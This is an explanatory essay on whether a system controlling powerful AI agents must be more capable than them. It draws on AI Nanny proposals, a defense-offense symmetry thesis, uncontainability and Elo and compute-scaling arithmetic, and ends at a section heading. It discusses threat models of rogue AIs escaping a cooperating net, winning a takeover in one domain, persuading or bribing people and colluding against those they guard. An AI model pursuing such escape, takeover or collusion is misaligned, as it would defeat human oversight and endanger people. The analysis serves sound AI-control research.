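# Must a system that controls powerful AI agents out-think them?

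## What is a control solution, and what would it mean to out-think its competitors?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, often over many steps and without a person approving each one. If companies, governments and private individuals all build capable agents, some of the agents' goals will conflict. Some agents may also be dangerous, either because their makers want them to be or because their makers failed to give them the goals they intended. A control solution is any arrangement meant to stop powerful agents from causing a catastrophe. It can be an AI system, an institution, a set of rules, or a mix of these. The controller is the system or coalition that carries out the arrangement. A competitor is an agent that has aims conflicting with the controller's and acts to defeat it.

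Controllers work in a contested environment, where other agents respond to the controller's moves and try to exploit its mistakes. A bank's fraud department also works in one, because fraudsters change their methods once the department recognizes them, whereas the sea does not adapt to a flood barrier. How well the department must reason therefore depends on how well the fraudsters reason, and the same is true of a controller of AI agents.

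### Making one AI safe and making every AI safe

Much of the research on AI safety concerns a single system. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call such work local. It includes alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) and boxing (cutting it off from the outside world). A global solution ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. Local solutions don't guarantee this, because one laboratory could align its own system perfectly while another makes no attempt to align its own. To become global, a local solution needs some way to spread, such as an international agreement or a first AI that is built on it and becomes the only global power.

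Turchin and his co-authors sort the global solutions by how many AI systems eventually exist, and arrive at four groups.

In the "no AI" group, governments ban advanced AI or cut off something its builders need. The scarcest input the paper lists is chip factories, with about 200 in the world. A ban would need an agency with the power to use force, in effect a world government for containing AI. The paper rejects the whole group as unethical and unworkable.

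In the "one AI" group, the first superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) prevents anyone from creating another. This plan is risky even if the system does exactly what its makers want. If an American AI shut down a Chinese project, that might be an act of war under international law, and announcing a plan to build such an AI could provoke a preemptive strike.

A "net of AIs" relies on many systems that watch and restrain one another. Their combined intelligence is well above that of any single rogue, so they act as both a police force and a balance of power. The last group, "humans inside AI", makes people part of the system through brain implants or uploads (software emulations of a particular human brain). According to the paper, this system would still need AI police, because a more powerful AI that no longer needed its human parts could arise inside it.

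All four groups leave somebody with a policing job. A ban has violators to find, and a net has rogues to stop.

### The AI Nanny

The best-known design for a global police officer is the AI Nanny, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). This powerful but limited AI would keep the planet under control while people work out how to reach a good Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human ability to follow it. The Nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level, links to worldwide surveillance, and control of a very large number of robots. Its built-in goals would include strong inhibitions against rewriting those goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. Its mandate would be to prevent technologies that threatened its work and to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.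 The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), describes the Nanny as having "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers".

"Mildly" understates the gap Goertzel has in mind. In the 2011 text he puts the Nanny perhaps "as far above humans as humans are above apes", and he relies on that gap to answer the objection that somebody might build something smarter than the Nanny. He compares the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps. This reply works for human inventors relying on their own wits, but much less well for inventors who already have AI systems near the Nanny's level. Goertzel comes close to conceding this elsewhere in the piece. Steve Omohundro argues that AI systems in general will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answers that this applies to an AI competing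 with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have none unless someone slipped past its defences and built one. In a world that already has many capable agents, the Nanny would ordinarily have rough equals.

A second objection concerns the Nanny itself. The LessWrong wiki entry *Nanny AI* reports the view of Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI, that is, an AI whose goals stay good for people however intelligent it becomes. If so, the Nanny buys no time. Turchin and colleagues respond by spreading the idea over four levels of intelligence:

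1. a surveillance system without much intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI;
2. an AI whose strength lies in stored knowledge and models more than in fresh reasoning, or alternatively a human upload running at high speed;
3. a police net of narrow AIs, each good at a limited range of tasks;
4. Goertzel's Nanny, with its ape-to-human lead.

They write that the top level brings exactly the same control problems as any other strong AI. For a weaker system, they hope for a "Goldilocks' path" between its ability to control research and people's ability to control it.

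Turchin goes further in *Narrow AI Nanny*, arguing that the guardian should not be superintelligent at all, since a superintelligent guardian would itself have to be controlled. His guardian would be a global surveillance state running on narrow AI, with large amounts of data making up for its limited "pure" intelligence. One of his precedents is the bombe, the electromechanical machine that helped the Allies break the German Enigma cipher. It could do only one thing, but it gave the Allies a decisive view into Germany's plans. Turchin also points out that the smaller the advantage, the riskier and more uncertain its use, and the more violent the process could become. He doubts that a lead based on narrow AI would last much more than a year.

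The two proposals conflict, and the choice between them depends on how large a lead the controller needs. Making the controller more capable helps it against its competitors, but also makes it more dangerous to the people it protects if its goals turn out to be slightly wrong. If a small lead is enough, people may be able to build a controller that they can still inspect, correct and switch off. If the controller has to be far ahead of everything else, it becomes the largest risk on the planet, and people should solve alignment before building it.

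### Games, strategies and gaps

Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Game theorists call any such situation a game.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Poker among friends is zero-sum because every pound one player wins is a pound another loses. In a general-sum game, gains and losses need not cancel. Two drivers who meet at a single-lane bridge both lose if they collide, and both do fairly well if one waits. The struggle between a controller and a competitor is usually general-sum, even if it looks zero-sum, because both sides may want to avoid a war that would wreck what they hope to use. This matters because some of the strongest guarantees in game theory hold for two-player zero-sum games and do not automatically extend to general-sum games.

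A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in every possible situation. For example, a commuter's strategy might be to take the train, or the bus if the train is late. A fixed strategy is a rule of action, possibly randomised, that a player works out in advance and then follows without fresh reasoning about the opponent. Ticket inspectors follow a fixed strategy if they draw lots each morning to choose which trains to check. They do not need to be cleverer than the fare dodgers. However intelligent a dodger is, he could study the inspectors for a year and learn only the odds of meeting one, not which trains they will check tomorrow.

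The capability gap is the difference in reasoning ability between controller and competitor, measured where possible by their results against each other. If one chess player takes 75 points from 100 games against another, those results measure the gap without a definition of intelligence. Outside chess, the gap has several components. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists quality of thought, cheapness and speed as separate ways for an AI to be superior, so a controller might be ahead in one and behind in another. It also gives the counterargument that people own software far superior to themselves and do not seem to lose power by it. For example, a phone that easily beats its owner at chess does not threaten the owner. Superiority starts to matter for control when the superior system is working for an opponent of the controller.

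### Three ways to out-think an opponent

In ordinary speech, "out-thinking" an opponent covers three abilities: predicting what the opponent will do, finding better moves than the opponent does, and finding moves the opponent never considered. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others.

Prediction is the most demanding form of out-thinking. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, calls an agent uncontainable when an observer cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or say sharply what it can and cannot do. Its classic example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot fully predict a stronger one.

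The explainer *What is Vinge's principle?* states the general rule that in a rich domain, a less intelligent system cannot predict the exact actions of a more intelligent one, even if it knows the other's goal. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich when it has too many irregular possibilities for an agent to find all the best strategies by searching, and when its known rules do not firmly limit what someone could achieve. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because a careful child can find a best move in every position and so hold a superintelligent computer to a draw.

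Finding better moves than an opponent requires much less than predicting the opponent's moves. A grandmaster beats a club player by replying well to each move, without having to guess it in advance. Head-to-head results most directly measure the ability to find better moves, so the capability gap mostly reflects that ability.

Finding moves the opponent never considered is a separate form of out-thinking, and it is the difficult one for a controller. The Arbital entry points out that an AI that is less competent than people overall might still surprise them by searching a part of the possibilities that they handle badly. A controller could therefore be the better reasoner on any fair test and still face a plan it had not imagined. In the extreme case, it would not recognise the plan even after seeing it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to someone in the 11th century looking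 at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner without knowing the laws of nature that make it work.

How much a competitor can surprise a controller depends on where they compete. Yudkowsky gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine every move the program might make, but knows it will not knock the board over. A controller that can restrict its competitors to a few tools and connections faces fewer surprises from them.

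### Three answers and two standards

The possible answers, which no single author set out as rivals, come from scattered writing on AI guardians, computer security and game theory, and fall roughly into three groups.

One answer is that the controller must match or exceed every agent it faces. The LessWrong post *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* presents a version of this view, in which a defending AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against, and concludes that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI. The thesis is more about which abilities the defender needs than how much of each, since the defender may need a higher or lower level of each ability than the attacker has. The post presents the thesis as tentative and probably too strong as stated.

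Another answer is that a small margin is enough. Goertzel's description of a mildly superhuman guardian fits this answer, though his example of apes does not. Turchin and colleagues offer a better example. They suggest that if one AI leaves a cooperating net to improve itself without limit, the net will stay ahead of it for some time, probably long enough to stop it. In that case the controller needs a temporary lead and has to use it promptly.

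The remaining answer is that a well-chosen fixed strategy can make up for weaker reasoning. Turchin and his co-authors describe something close to this, a Nanny that runs largely on a database of "pre-recorded solutions". A working example from computer security comes up in the discussion under the symmetry post. The team behind seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), proved mathematically that their code rules out large classes of attack. The proof holds whoever the attacker is, and writing it took skills quite unlike a hacker's. But an attacker who thinks of something the proof doesn't cover may still succeed.

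Which answer looks best depends on what counts as success. A controller might aim to come out ahead overall, like a supermarket that makes a profit despite losing stock to shoplifters every week. Or it might have to avoid even a single defeat, like the operator of a nuclear reactor. A modest advantage in reasoning helps a lot with the first goal but much less with the second, because even a small chance of defeat in each encounter adds up over many encounters.

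Catastrophic risk from AI is a reason to apply the stricter standard. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, divide defence into cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure. They warn that an offensive AI can break the entire defence by winning in any one domain sufficient for takeover, and that it can ignore laws that bind the defender. Turchin and colleagues similarly worry that a rogue AI might build an engineered virus or a very large nuclear bomb before the others in their own net of AIs could restrain it. Still, many defeats are recoverable. A controller that loses a server to a competitor can rebuild it and fix the vulnerability, so the reactor's standard applies only to losses that nobody can undo. The number of such losses depends partly on how people build other systems, for instance on whether one stolen password can give access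 to a whole power grid.

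## Why might the controller need to be at least as capable as the agents it controls?

When a loss would be permanent, a controller has to fix the weakness that would allow it before any competitor exploits it. If a competitor is better at finding weaknesses, the controller seems bound to miss one eventually. This worry motivates the case for parity, the view that the controller must be at least as capable as its strongest competitor. The case has two main parts, one about the abilities that attack and defence share and the other about moves that a weaker reasoner can't foresee.

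### The symmetry thesis

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* replies to people who think the world can avoid the danger by simply not building dangerous AI. Its author answers that somebody needs an aligned AI to make sure that no one builds dangerous AI, or that it never gathers enough resources to be a threat. Defender and attacker then play an asymmetric game, meaning that they have different tasks, as when a burglar tries to get into a house and the householder tries to keep him out. Football is symmetric because both teams are trying to do the same thing. The author accepts that the two sides of an asymmetric game don't obviously need the same abilities, so the thesis needs some support.

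The claim that a defending AI needs broadly all of the attacker's capabilities applies only to a defence that must hold indefinitely without itself harming humanity's potential. These conditions exclude many apparent counterexamples. Governments with no advanced AI might stop a rogue system by destroying every data centre and chip factory on Earth, but this would do enormous harm. The claim also doesn't cover a guardian that only has to buy time, such as Goertzel's AI Nanny, which has a limit of 200 years.

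The author also argues, more concretely, that a defending AI with the same starting resources as the attacker should be able to do all the damage the attacker could do with them. Suppose a rogue AI with ten million pounds and a rented data centre could black out a continent. The controller would then need to be able to cause the same blackout with the same resources, even though its goals would stop it from trying.

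This concrete version is stricter than the thesis, which does not specify how strong each capability must be. An AI with all of the attacker's skills at a lower level would usually do less damage on the same budget, so it would satisfy the thesis but not the concrete version.

The post's conclusion that weak AI can't defend against strong AI has a similar problem. It follows if "weak" means lacking some skill altogether, but not if it means having every skill and being somewhat worse at each, which is the usual kind of capability gap. The post supports its conclusion with analogies and mechanisms rather than a solid argument.

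### Police, terrorists and hackers

A controller of AI agents can be compared to the security services that protect a state from terrorists. Both terrorists and the officers who confront them need to be able to fight with guns and to find weak points, whether to attack or protect them. Officers also need to track and monitor suspects, a skill for which terrorists have little use. On this view, fewer skills are needed only by the attacker than only by the defender, so the defender needs more skills overall.

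The other analogy is with computer security. People who write malware and people who stop it both understand computer systems and how they fail. Criminal hackers have gone on to do useful security work, and security specialists could write malware if they wanted to.

Both comparisons are reasonable, but they concern which skills the defender needs. A hacker who changes sides brings knowledge that the defenders can use, but it doesn't follow that a defender must be as good as the best attacker. Few attackers or defenders understand every layer of a computer, and most manage by knowing the layers they work on. A hospital technician may install a software update without knowing what flaw it fixes, and the hospital still benefits from the skill of somebody at the software company who understood the flaw. Only some members of the defending side therefore need that skill. If a controller consists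 of many systems and people, one very capable component that finds flaws might protect thousands of simple ones.

Another weakness of the analogy with terrorism is that the state nearly always survives when its security services fail. Their record therefore can't show how good a defender must be when a single failure is fatal.

### What attack and defence have in common

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* gives three mechanisms that might make the thesis true, and they don't all support parity to the same degree.

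The first is a shared world-model, an understanding of how the domain works. The attacker has to find and exploit only one vulnerability, while the defender has to find and protect all of them, so they need different plans. But both have to understand programming, operating systems and networks, and how such systems come to have vulnerabilities.

This mechanism shows that the controller needs the same knowledge as its competitors, but not that it needs to reason as well as they do. A grandmaster beats a club player even though both know the rules of chess and may own the same books on openings. Knowledge is also easier to share than reasoning ability, since one agent can work something out and thousands of others can look it up.

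The controller's world-model goes out of date when a competitor's own research uncovers something nobody else knows, such as a new class of software flaw. It stays out of date until the controller makes the same discovery, obtains the competitor's results or sees the flaw in use. To keep up with a competitor that does research quickly, the controller has to do research about as quickly or have a good way of watching the competitor. The controller may therefore need to reason as well as the competitor in order to know as much, but only if the competitor is making discoveries that matter and can keep them secret.

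A better argument for a highly capable controller is that defenders have to search their own systems for vulnerabilities. They have to search thoroughly when one failure would do too much damage for them to wait for an attack and then respond. The attacker's task is easier because it needs to find only one vulnerability that the defenders missed.

An example with invented numbers shows how much easier the attacker's task is. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, any one of which would be fatal. The defender has a 95% chance of finding and fixing each flaw, while the attacker, a much worse searcher, has only a 10% chance of finding each one. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the defender misses a particular flaw and the attacker finds it is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005. The chance of this happening with at least one flaw is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. To reduce that to 1%, the defender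 would have to find and fix about 99.9% of the flaws.

On these numbers, equal ability is far from enough, and even a large lead leaves the defender in serious danger. But the danger depends on more than how well each side searches. With 5 fatal flaws instead of 100, the same attacker succeeds about 2.5% of the time. The risk also falls if attacker and defender tend to look in the same places, because the attacker then misses many of the flaws the defender missed. And if the damage from most flaws takes only a day to repair, the defender can let attackers find some of them and fix each one after it is used. The search argument is therefore strongest for a system with many hidden flaws and no way to recover from an attack, and people have some choice about whether to build such systems.

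A controller might also need to match its agents' capability because asymmetric contests contain symmetric ones. A war between an occupying army and a guerrilla force is asymmetric overall, but much of it consists of one team of soldiers shooting at another, and both teams need marksmanship, tactical skill and coordination. A controller of AI agents would get into similar skirmishes. It might bid against a competitor for computing power, or fight over a server on which each side can undo the other's changes within seconds. The better reasoner would tend to win these encounters, just as the better player tends to win at chess.

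The controller has to match its competitors only in the symmetric subgames that it can't avoid and must win. It can lose some subgames and still win overall, and it can sometimes change the rules so that a subgame never happens. Suppose a competitor is good at talking bank clerks into transferring money. The controller could try to be more persuasive than the competitor, which would take at least equal skill. Alternatively, the bank could require two signatures and a day's delay for every large transfer. The competitor might still get round these rules, but the bank wouldn't have to win an argument with it.

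### Moves that nobody listed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a different reason for wanting a highly capable controller. In a rich domain, which has no firm limits and too many possibilities to search, a smarter agent may have winning options that the weaker side can't list in advance. If the weaker side defends itself by listing threats and addressing each one, its list will have gaps, and it won't know where they are.

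A player who knows the best move in every position of noughts and crosses cannot be beaten, however intelligent the opponent. But Yudkowsky writes in the Arbital entry on uncontainability that this holds only if a machine playing the game cannot affect anything outside it. He imagines one that rearranges some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The machine had these physical options from the start, and perfect play does not block them.

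The notes in *Rich domain* describe a spectrum on which real-world noughts and crosses lies beyond "logical" go (go as a pure set of rules). Go has vastly more positions, but a player of real-world noughts and crosses could bribe bystanders, which is impossible in abstract go. The human brain, the internet and the real world lie further along the spectrum, in that order.

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* illustrates the idea with ways to win a game of chess against a person in a real room. A player could choose moves likely to fool that particular opponent. He could also annoy her, drug her, shoot her, move the pieces while she isn't looking, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that she seems to have cheated. Or he could get what he wanted from winning, such as the prize money, in some entirely different way. Being good at chess helps the opponent guard against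 very few of these.

The example supports Yudkowsky's claim that a list of threats will have gaps, but it is a flawed argument for parity because a more intelligent controller couldn't complete the list either. Someone who remembers the cameras and forgets the referees isn't necessarily less intelligent than the cheat. *Rich domain* mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, that made a radio out of transistors to get a clock circuit. The program found this odd solution without general intelligence. Even a controller far ahead of every competitor would sometimes face surprises like this.

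If safety depends on a complete list of the plans agents might try, a controller cannot produce that list, even if it is far more capable than the agents. More reasoning does make the list longer, though, and it improves the odds that the controller will recognise a strange plan in time to stop it.

A rich domain doesn't give an attacker unlimited options. Most physical things affect one another, but many of these effects are useless to an attacker. For example, a pebble thrown on Earth exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the Moon, but Arbital treats this as an effect that an AI could not use. The complexity of the world isn't enough to show that a controller is in danger. One also has to show that an attacker can steer events to a harmful result.

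The case is stronger when the competitor knows facts that the controller doesn't. Yudkowsky calls this strong uncontainability in his Arbital entry, and his medieval observer with the air-conditioner drawing is the standard example. Such a controller might read a competitor's whole plan, see nothing wrong and approve it. Thinking harder about familiar facts wouldn't help much, since even the cleverest person of the 11th century had no theory of how pressure affects temperature. The controller would need to gain the missing knowledge through research or get access to someone else's knowledge, as with the shared world-model.

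A large group of AIs might also match a more capable agent even if none of its members could alone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that it isn't clear what strategic advantage a superintelligence has over large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than people. He finds it plausible but not obvious that only another superintelligent agent could stop one from gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. For a group of weaker AIs to do this, its members would have to not collude against the people they were guarding.

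### Blocking a whole category of attack

The post *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* contains the best argument against the thesis it proposes. The attacker has to prove that at least one vulnerability exists ("∃ vulnerability"), while the defender has to prove that there are none ("∀ secure").

A defender may have millions of places to check, but can sometimes stop a whole category of attack with a general measure, without understanding each attack in it. Similarly, a person can prove that no even number ends in a 7 without examining the even numbers one at a time.

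People often guard against threats without knowing exactly what they are. Boiling drinking water kills nearly all the germs in it, whether or not anyone has identified them. A computer with no network connection is safe from attacks that arrive over a network, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The author's own example is formally verified software, such as the seL4 microkernel.

A measure like this works even in a domain too large to search, because it supplies the firm limit that rich domains lack. In the earlier example of chess in a real room, the weaker player could insist on playing from another building, with a clerk who carries only legal moves between the players. She still can't foresee her opponent's moves, and she will probably still lose. But he can no longer drug her or swap the pieces while she looks away, and she didn't have to think of either trick to prevent it.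 A controller might accept the same arrangement if it can tolerate defeats inside the limit and the catastrophes all lie outside it.

Even the 11th-century observer could stop a 21st-century visitor from cooling his house. He could turn away all the visitor's luggage, which requires no knowledge of physics. Searching it would be useless, because he wouldn't recognise an air conditioner if he found one.

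A crude block needs little understanding, but it tends to stop many harmless things too. Someone who turns away every visitor also turns away any medicines they bring. If a controller cut every computer off from every network, it would stop network attacks, but it would also stop most of the world's business. Examples like this don't refute the symmetry thesis, because it requires a defence that leaves humanity's potential intact. A more selective block would stop attacks and let ordinary traffic through, but the controller would have to tell the two apart, which gets harder as competitors become better at disguising attacks. In such domains, a less capable controller may still be able to keep people safe, but it has to forbid more.

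The limit may also be incomplete. The clerk who carries the chess moves might take a bribe, and a computer without a network cable might still contain parts that can work as a radio. Arbital discusses this problem for Oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. One could try to make an Oracle safe by restricting its options so severely that its domain is no longer rich, even for the Oracle, but it is hard to know whether the restriction has worked. Arbital's example of a sufficiently simple system is a machine that only reports whether mathematical statements have a proof from the standard axioms of set theory. Arbital advises assuming that any superintelligence with more complicated options has a substantial chance of being uncontainable.

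That advice is about superintelligence, which might find the smallest loophole in a safety argument. A competitor only slightly more capable than the controller would be less likely to find it, so an imperfect block might hold against that competitor for a long time. How well a block works therefore depends on the competitor's ability, unless the block has no holes.

Designing a good limit takes a lot of intelligence too, but the controller doesn't have to supply it during the contest. People and AI systems can work on the design for years beforehand and test it against each other's attacks. The controller can then rely on a limit it could never have invented, much as the hospital technician relies on an update somebody else wrote. But for some kinds of attack, such as persuasion, nobody has found a limit that people would accept. If a competitor can talk to millions of people in ordinary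 language, no simple rule separates its harmful arguments from everyone else's honest ones. The controller has to judge each new argument as it appears, and the better it reasons, the fewer it will misjudge.

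## How much does a small advantage in reasoning buy?

A controller that reasons slightly better than a competitor will misjudge fewer arguments, overlook fewer flaws and win more of the contests it can't avoid. The size of these gains depends on the capability gap. Chess players have measured such gaps for decades, and their method gives a first estimate.

### What a rating gap predicts

Arpad Elo proposed the rating system that chess officials adopted. Each player has a number that goes up after good results and down after bad ones, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other. If one player is *d* points above another, the formula is:

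expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The score is the average number of points per game, with one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. The 400 is a convention. Equal players each expect to score 50%. A rating lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. In a game without draws, every 400 rating points multiply the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so the odds are 10 to 1 at 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800.

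The pseudonymous writer Gwern applies the formula to Magnus Carlsen in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, and the chess program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. The 476-point gap gives Komodo a chance of about 94% of winning each game. It needs three wins to take a five-game match, and its chance of getting them is about 99.8%, so Carlsen would win only about one match in 500. These figures assume no draws. Strong players often draw, so a 94% score might instead mean 88 wins and 12 draws in 100 games.

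A small advantage also compounds within a single game. According to *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games. That is about two better moves in a 40-move game. A player who wins 65% of single games has about a 76% chance of winning a five-game match.

Gwern also describes a "leaky pipeline", in which a result depends on a long series of steps, each of which can fail. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the plan 35% of the time. Raising its success rate per step to 95% raises its completion rate to 60%. A small advantage in reasoning therefore helps most in long plans, if the agent can't repair a failed step.

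### Coming out ahead or never losing

The Elo formula shows how much stricter the nuclear reactor's standard (never losing) is than the supermarket's (coming out ahead overall). The figures below are illustrative calculations, not results from a published study, and they assume that encounters are independent and that none ends in a draw.

Suppose a controller and a competitor each start with 50 of the world's 100 data centres. The loser of each contest hands one data centre to the winner, until one side has all 100. The controller has a 55% chance of winning each contest, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points.

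Mathematicians call this problem gambler's ruin. If *p* is the chance of winning a contest, *q* is the chance of losing it, and both sides start with *n* units, the chance of ending up with everything is:

1 / (1 + (q/p)^n)

Here (0.45/0.55)^50 is about 0.00004, so the controller ends up with everything about 99.996% of the time. The struggle takes about 500 contests on average, and the controller loses about 225 of them.

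The controller's odds of winning one contest are 55 to 45, and its odds of winning the whole struggle are that ratio raised to the 50th power. Elo points measure odds on a logarithmic scale, so a 35-point lead in each contest equals a lead of about 1,750 points in the whole struggle. Even a 51% chance per contest, a lead of about 7 points, gives the controller an 88% chance of taking everything.

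The same arithmetic would favour a competitor with a 35-point lead just as heavily.

Suppose the controller faces 1,000 encounters and any single loss is fatal. If it wins each encounter with probability *p*, it wins them all with probability *p*^1000. A 99% chance of winning them all requires *p* to be about 0.99999, or one loss in about 100,000 encounters. Under the Elo formula, this corresponds to a lead of about 2,000 points. Carlsen at his peak had roughly that lead over a beginner rated 880. With a lead of 35 points, the controller would have a 0.25% chance of surviving its first ten encounters.

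Regulators set safety standards comparable to a limit of one loss in 100,000. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites US standards that keep the fatality rate of aircraft below 10⁻⁵ per hour and core damage in nuclear reactors below 10⁻⁴ per year. However, engineers meet these standards mostly by guarding against wear, weather and human error, rather than against an opponent that studies the system to find ways to make it fail.

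The required lead grows by 400 points with each tenfold increase in the number of encounters or tenfold cut in the acceptable risk. With a million fatal encounters instead of 1,000, the controller would need a lead of about 3,200 points, and with only ten it would need about 1,200. If people can redesign their power grids and laboratories so that far fewer encounters are fatal, the required lead could fall by hundreds of points.

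### What the assumptions hide

Assuming that no games are drawn can make the strict standard look harder to meet than it is. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the project that develops the free chess engine Stockfish, includes a 1,000-game match between two copies of the engine, one with eight times as long to think as the other. The copy with more time scored 77.8%, a lead of about 218 Elo points. It lost 5 games and drew 434, whereas without draws the same score would mean 222 losses.

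Many of a controller's encounters end in something like a draw, such as when a competitor tries to break into a server and fails. If draws count as successes, the controller can be much safer than a rating gap suggests. But if every loss is fatal, even five losses in 1,000 games is far too many, because a player with that loss rate has less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000 games undefeated.

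Another assumption is that the sides contest one unit at a time, which favours the better reasoner. If each contest instead decides a tenth of all the data centres, a controller with a 55% chance of winning each contest has only a 73% chance of taking everything. If the competitor can force a single contest for everything, its chance of winning is 45%, compared with about 0.004% when the sides contest one unit at a time. A controller with a small lead should therefore seek many small contests and avoid large ones, while its competitors have the opposite incentive.

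Failures may also be correlated. If the controller runs the same software in every data centre, a competitor who finds one flaw might take over all of them in an afternoon. In the extreme case, where all the contests have the same result, compounding gives no benefit, and the chance of coming out ahead overall is the same 55% as the chance of winning one contest.

Correlation has the opposite effect on the strict standard. If all 1,000 encounters are bound to have the same outcome, they amount to a single encounter, and the controller needs a lead of only about 800 points for a 99% chance of surviving. Relying on this would be unwise, because a competitor can keep looking for an encounter that turns out differently.

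A more serious problem is that competitors adapt. They learn from failed attempts and choose where to make the next one. A controller might win 99% of encounters in a random sample and do much worse in the ones its competitors choose, and one rating can't describe both. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) says the Elo system's central limitation is that it assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock beats one who always chooses scissors, who beats one who always chooses paper, who beats the first player. Ratings are then useless for predicting the next match. Similarly, a controller could have the highest average rating of any system and still usually lose to one competitor.

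A lead of 2,000 points is far too large to measure directly. The weaker side would be expected to win about one game in 100,000, so researchers would need several hundred thousand games to check that rate. They could estimate the gap through a chain of players of intermediate strength, but any error in the assumed shape of the curve would build up along the chain. At such low rates of failure, losses may also have little to do with reasoning. If a controller crashes during one encounter in 10,000, and every crash causes a loss, it can't keep its losses to one in 100,000 however well it reasons.

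### What a lead costs in computing power

In a 2018 post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten noted that the ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line since the 1980s, while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially. He concluded that exponential growth in the inputs had produced only linear growth in playing skill. He used this in an argument based on computational complexity to question whether AI systems that design better AI systems would set off an intelligence explosion.

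Readers objected that a steady rise in Elo points could just as well count as exponential progress. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agrees that exponentiating the ratings gives a scale that makes the same predictions but grows exponentially. He still prefers Elo because chess officials chose it long before this debate, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into evenly spaced classes 200 points wide. The choice of scale doesn't matter much for a controller, because the extra computing power it needs for a given chance of beating a competitor is the same on either scale.

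*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that, in records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. In Go, the gain was 246 points. The engineers who built Deep Blue had used a similar rule of thumb, about 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

Historical records like these can't fully separate the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms, because both improved together. But the Stockfish match with unequal thinking time used the same program on both sides, and its result implies a gain of about 241 points for a tenfold increase in thinking time. The close agreement with the historical records is probably partly luck, since other tests of Stockfish give different rates.

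Jones's experiment is older but more controlled. He trained about 200 systems to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. In the range where extra computing power helped, training with ten times as much added about 500 Elo points. A system with twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two thirds of the games.

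Jones compares this with a toy model that he credits to Paul Christiano. Each player draws one random number per unit of computing power, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player has a two-thirds chance of winning. The odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' computing power. Jones suggests that Hex players might in effect be drawing from a pool of strategies, with the better strategy winning, but he admits that the match with his results could be a coincidence.

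The toy model makes it clear why the strict standard costs so much. To lose only one contest in 100,000, a player has to draw about 100,000 times as many numbers as the opponent. The measured rates for chess and Hex give the following costs, again as illustrative arithmetic:

| Lead in Elo points | Expected score | Computing advantage at the chess rate | Computing advantage at the Hex rate |
|---|---|---|---|
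| 35 | 55% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 100 | 64% | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 476 | 94% | 93 times | 9 times |
| 2,000 | 99.999% | 180 million times | 10,000 times |

It is easy to imagine a controller with 40% more computing power than its strongest competitor, but hard to imagine one with 180 million times as much unless the competitor is confined to very little hardware. By comparison, Thompson and his co-authors estimate that the computing power used by chess programs increased about 100 million times between 1957 and 2019.

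Later work found the same general pattern in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) covers AlphaZero agents for Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers. Their playing strength rises as a power of network size and of training compute, at least over part of the range, so their Elo ratings rise with the logarithm of each.

The rate also tends to fall as players get stronger. In games of 10 seconds a side (plus a tenth of a second per move), results from Stockfish's developers imply a gain of about 390 points from eight times the thinking time. In games of a minute a side, the gain was the 218 points already mentioned. Gains also shrank in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a hobbyist's experiment with more than 110,000 games. Each doubling of the number of positions searched added less than the one before, until a doubling added very little, though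 only a few hundred of the games tested the deepest searches.

### The ceiling on playing strength

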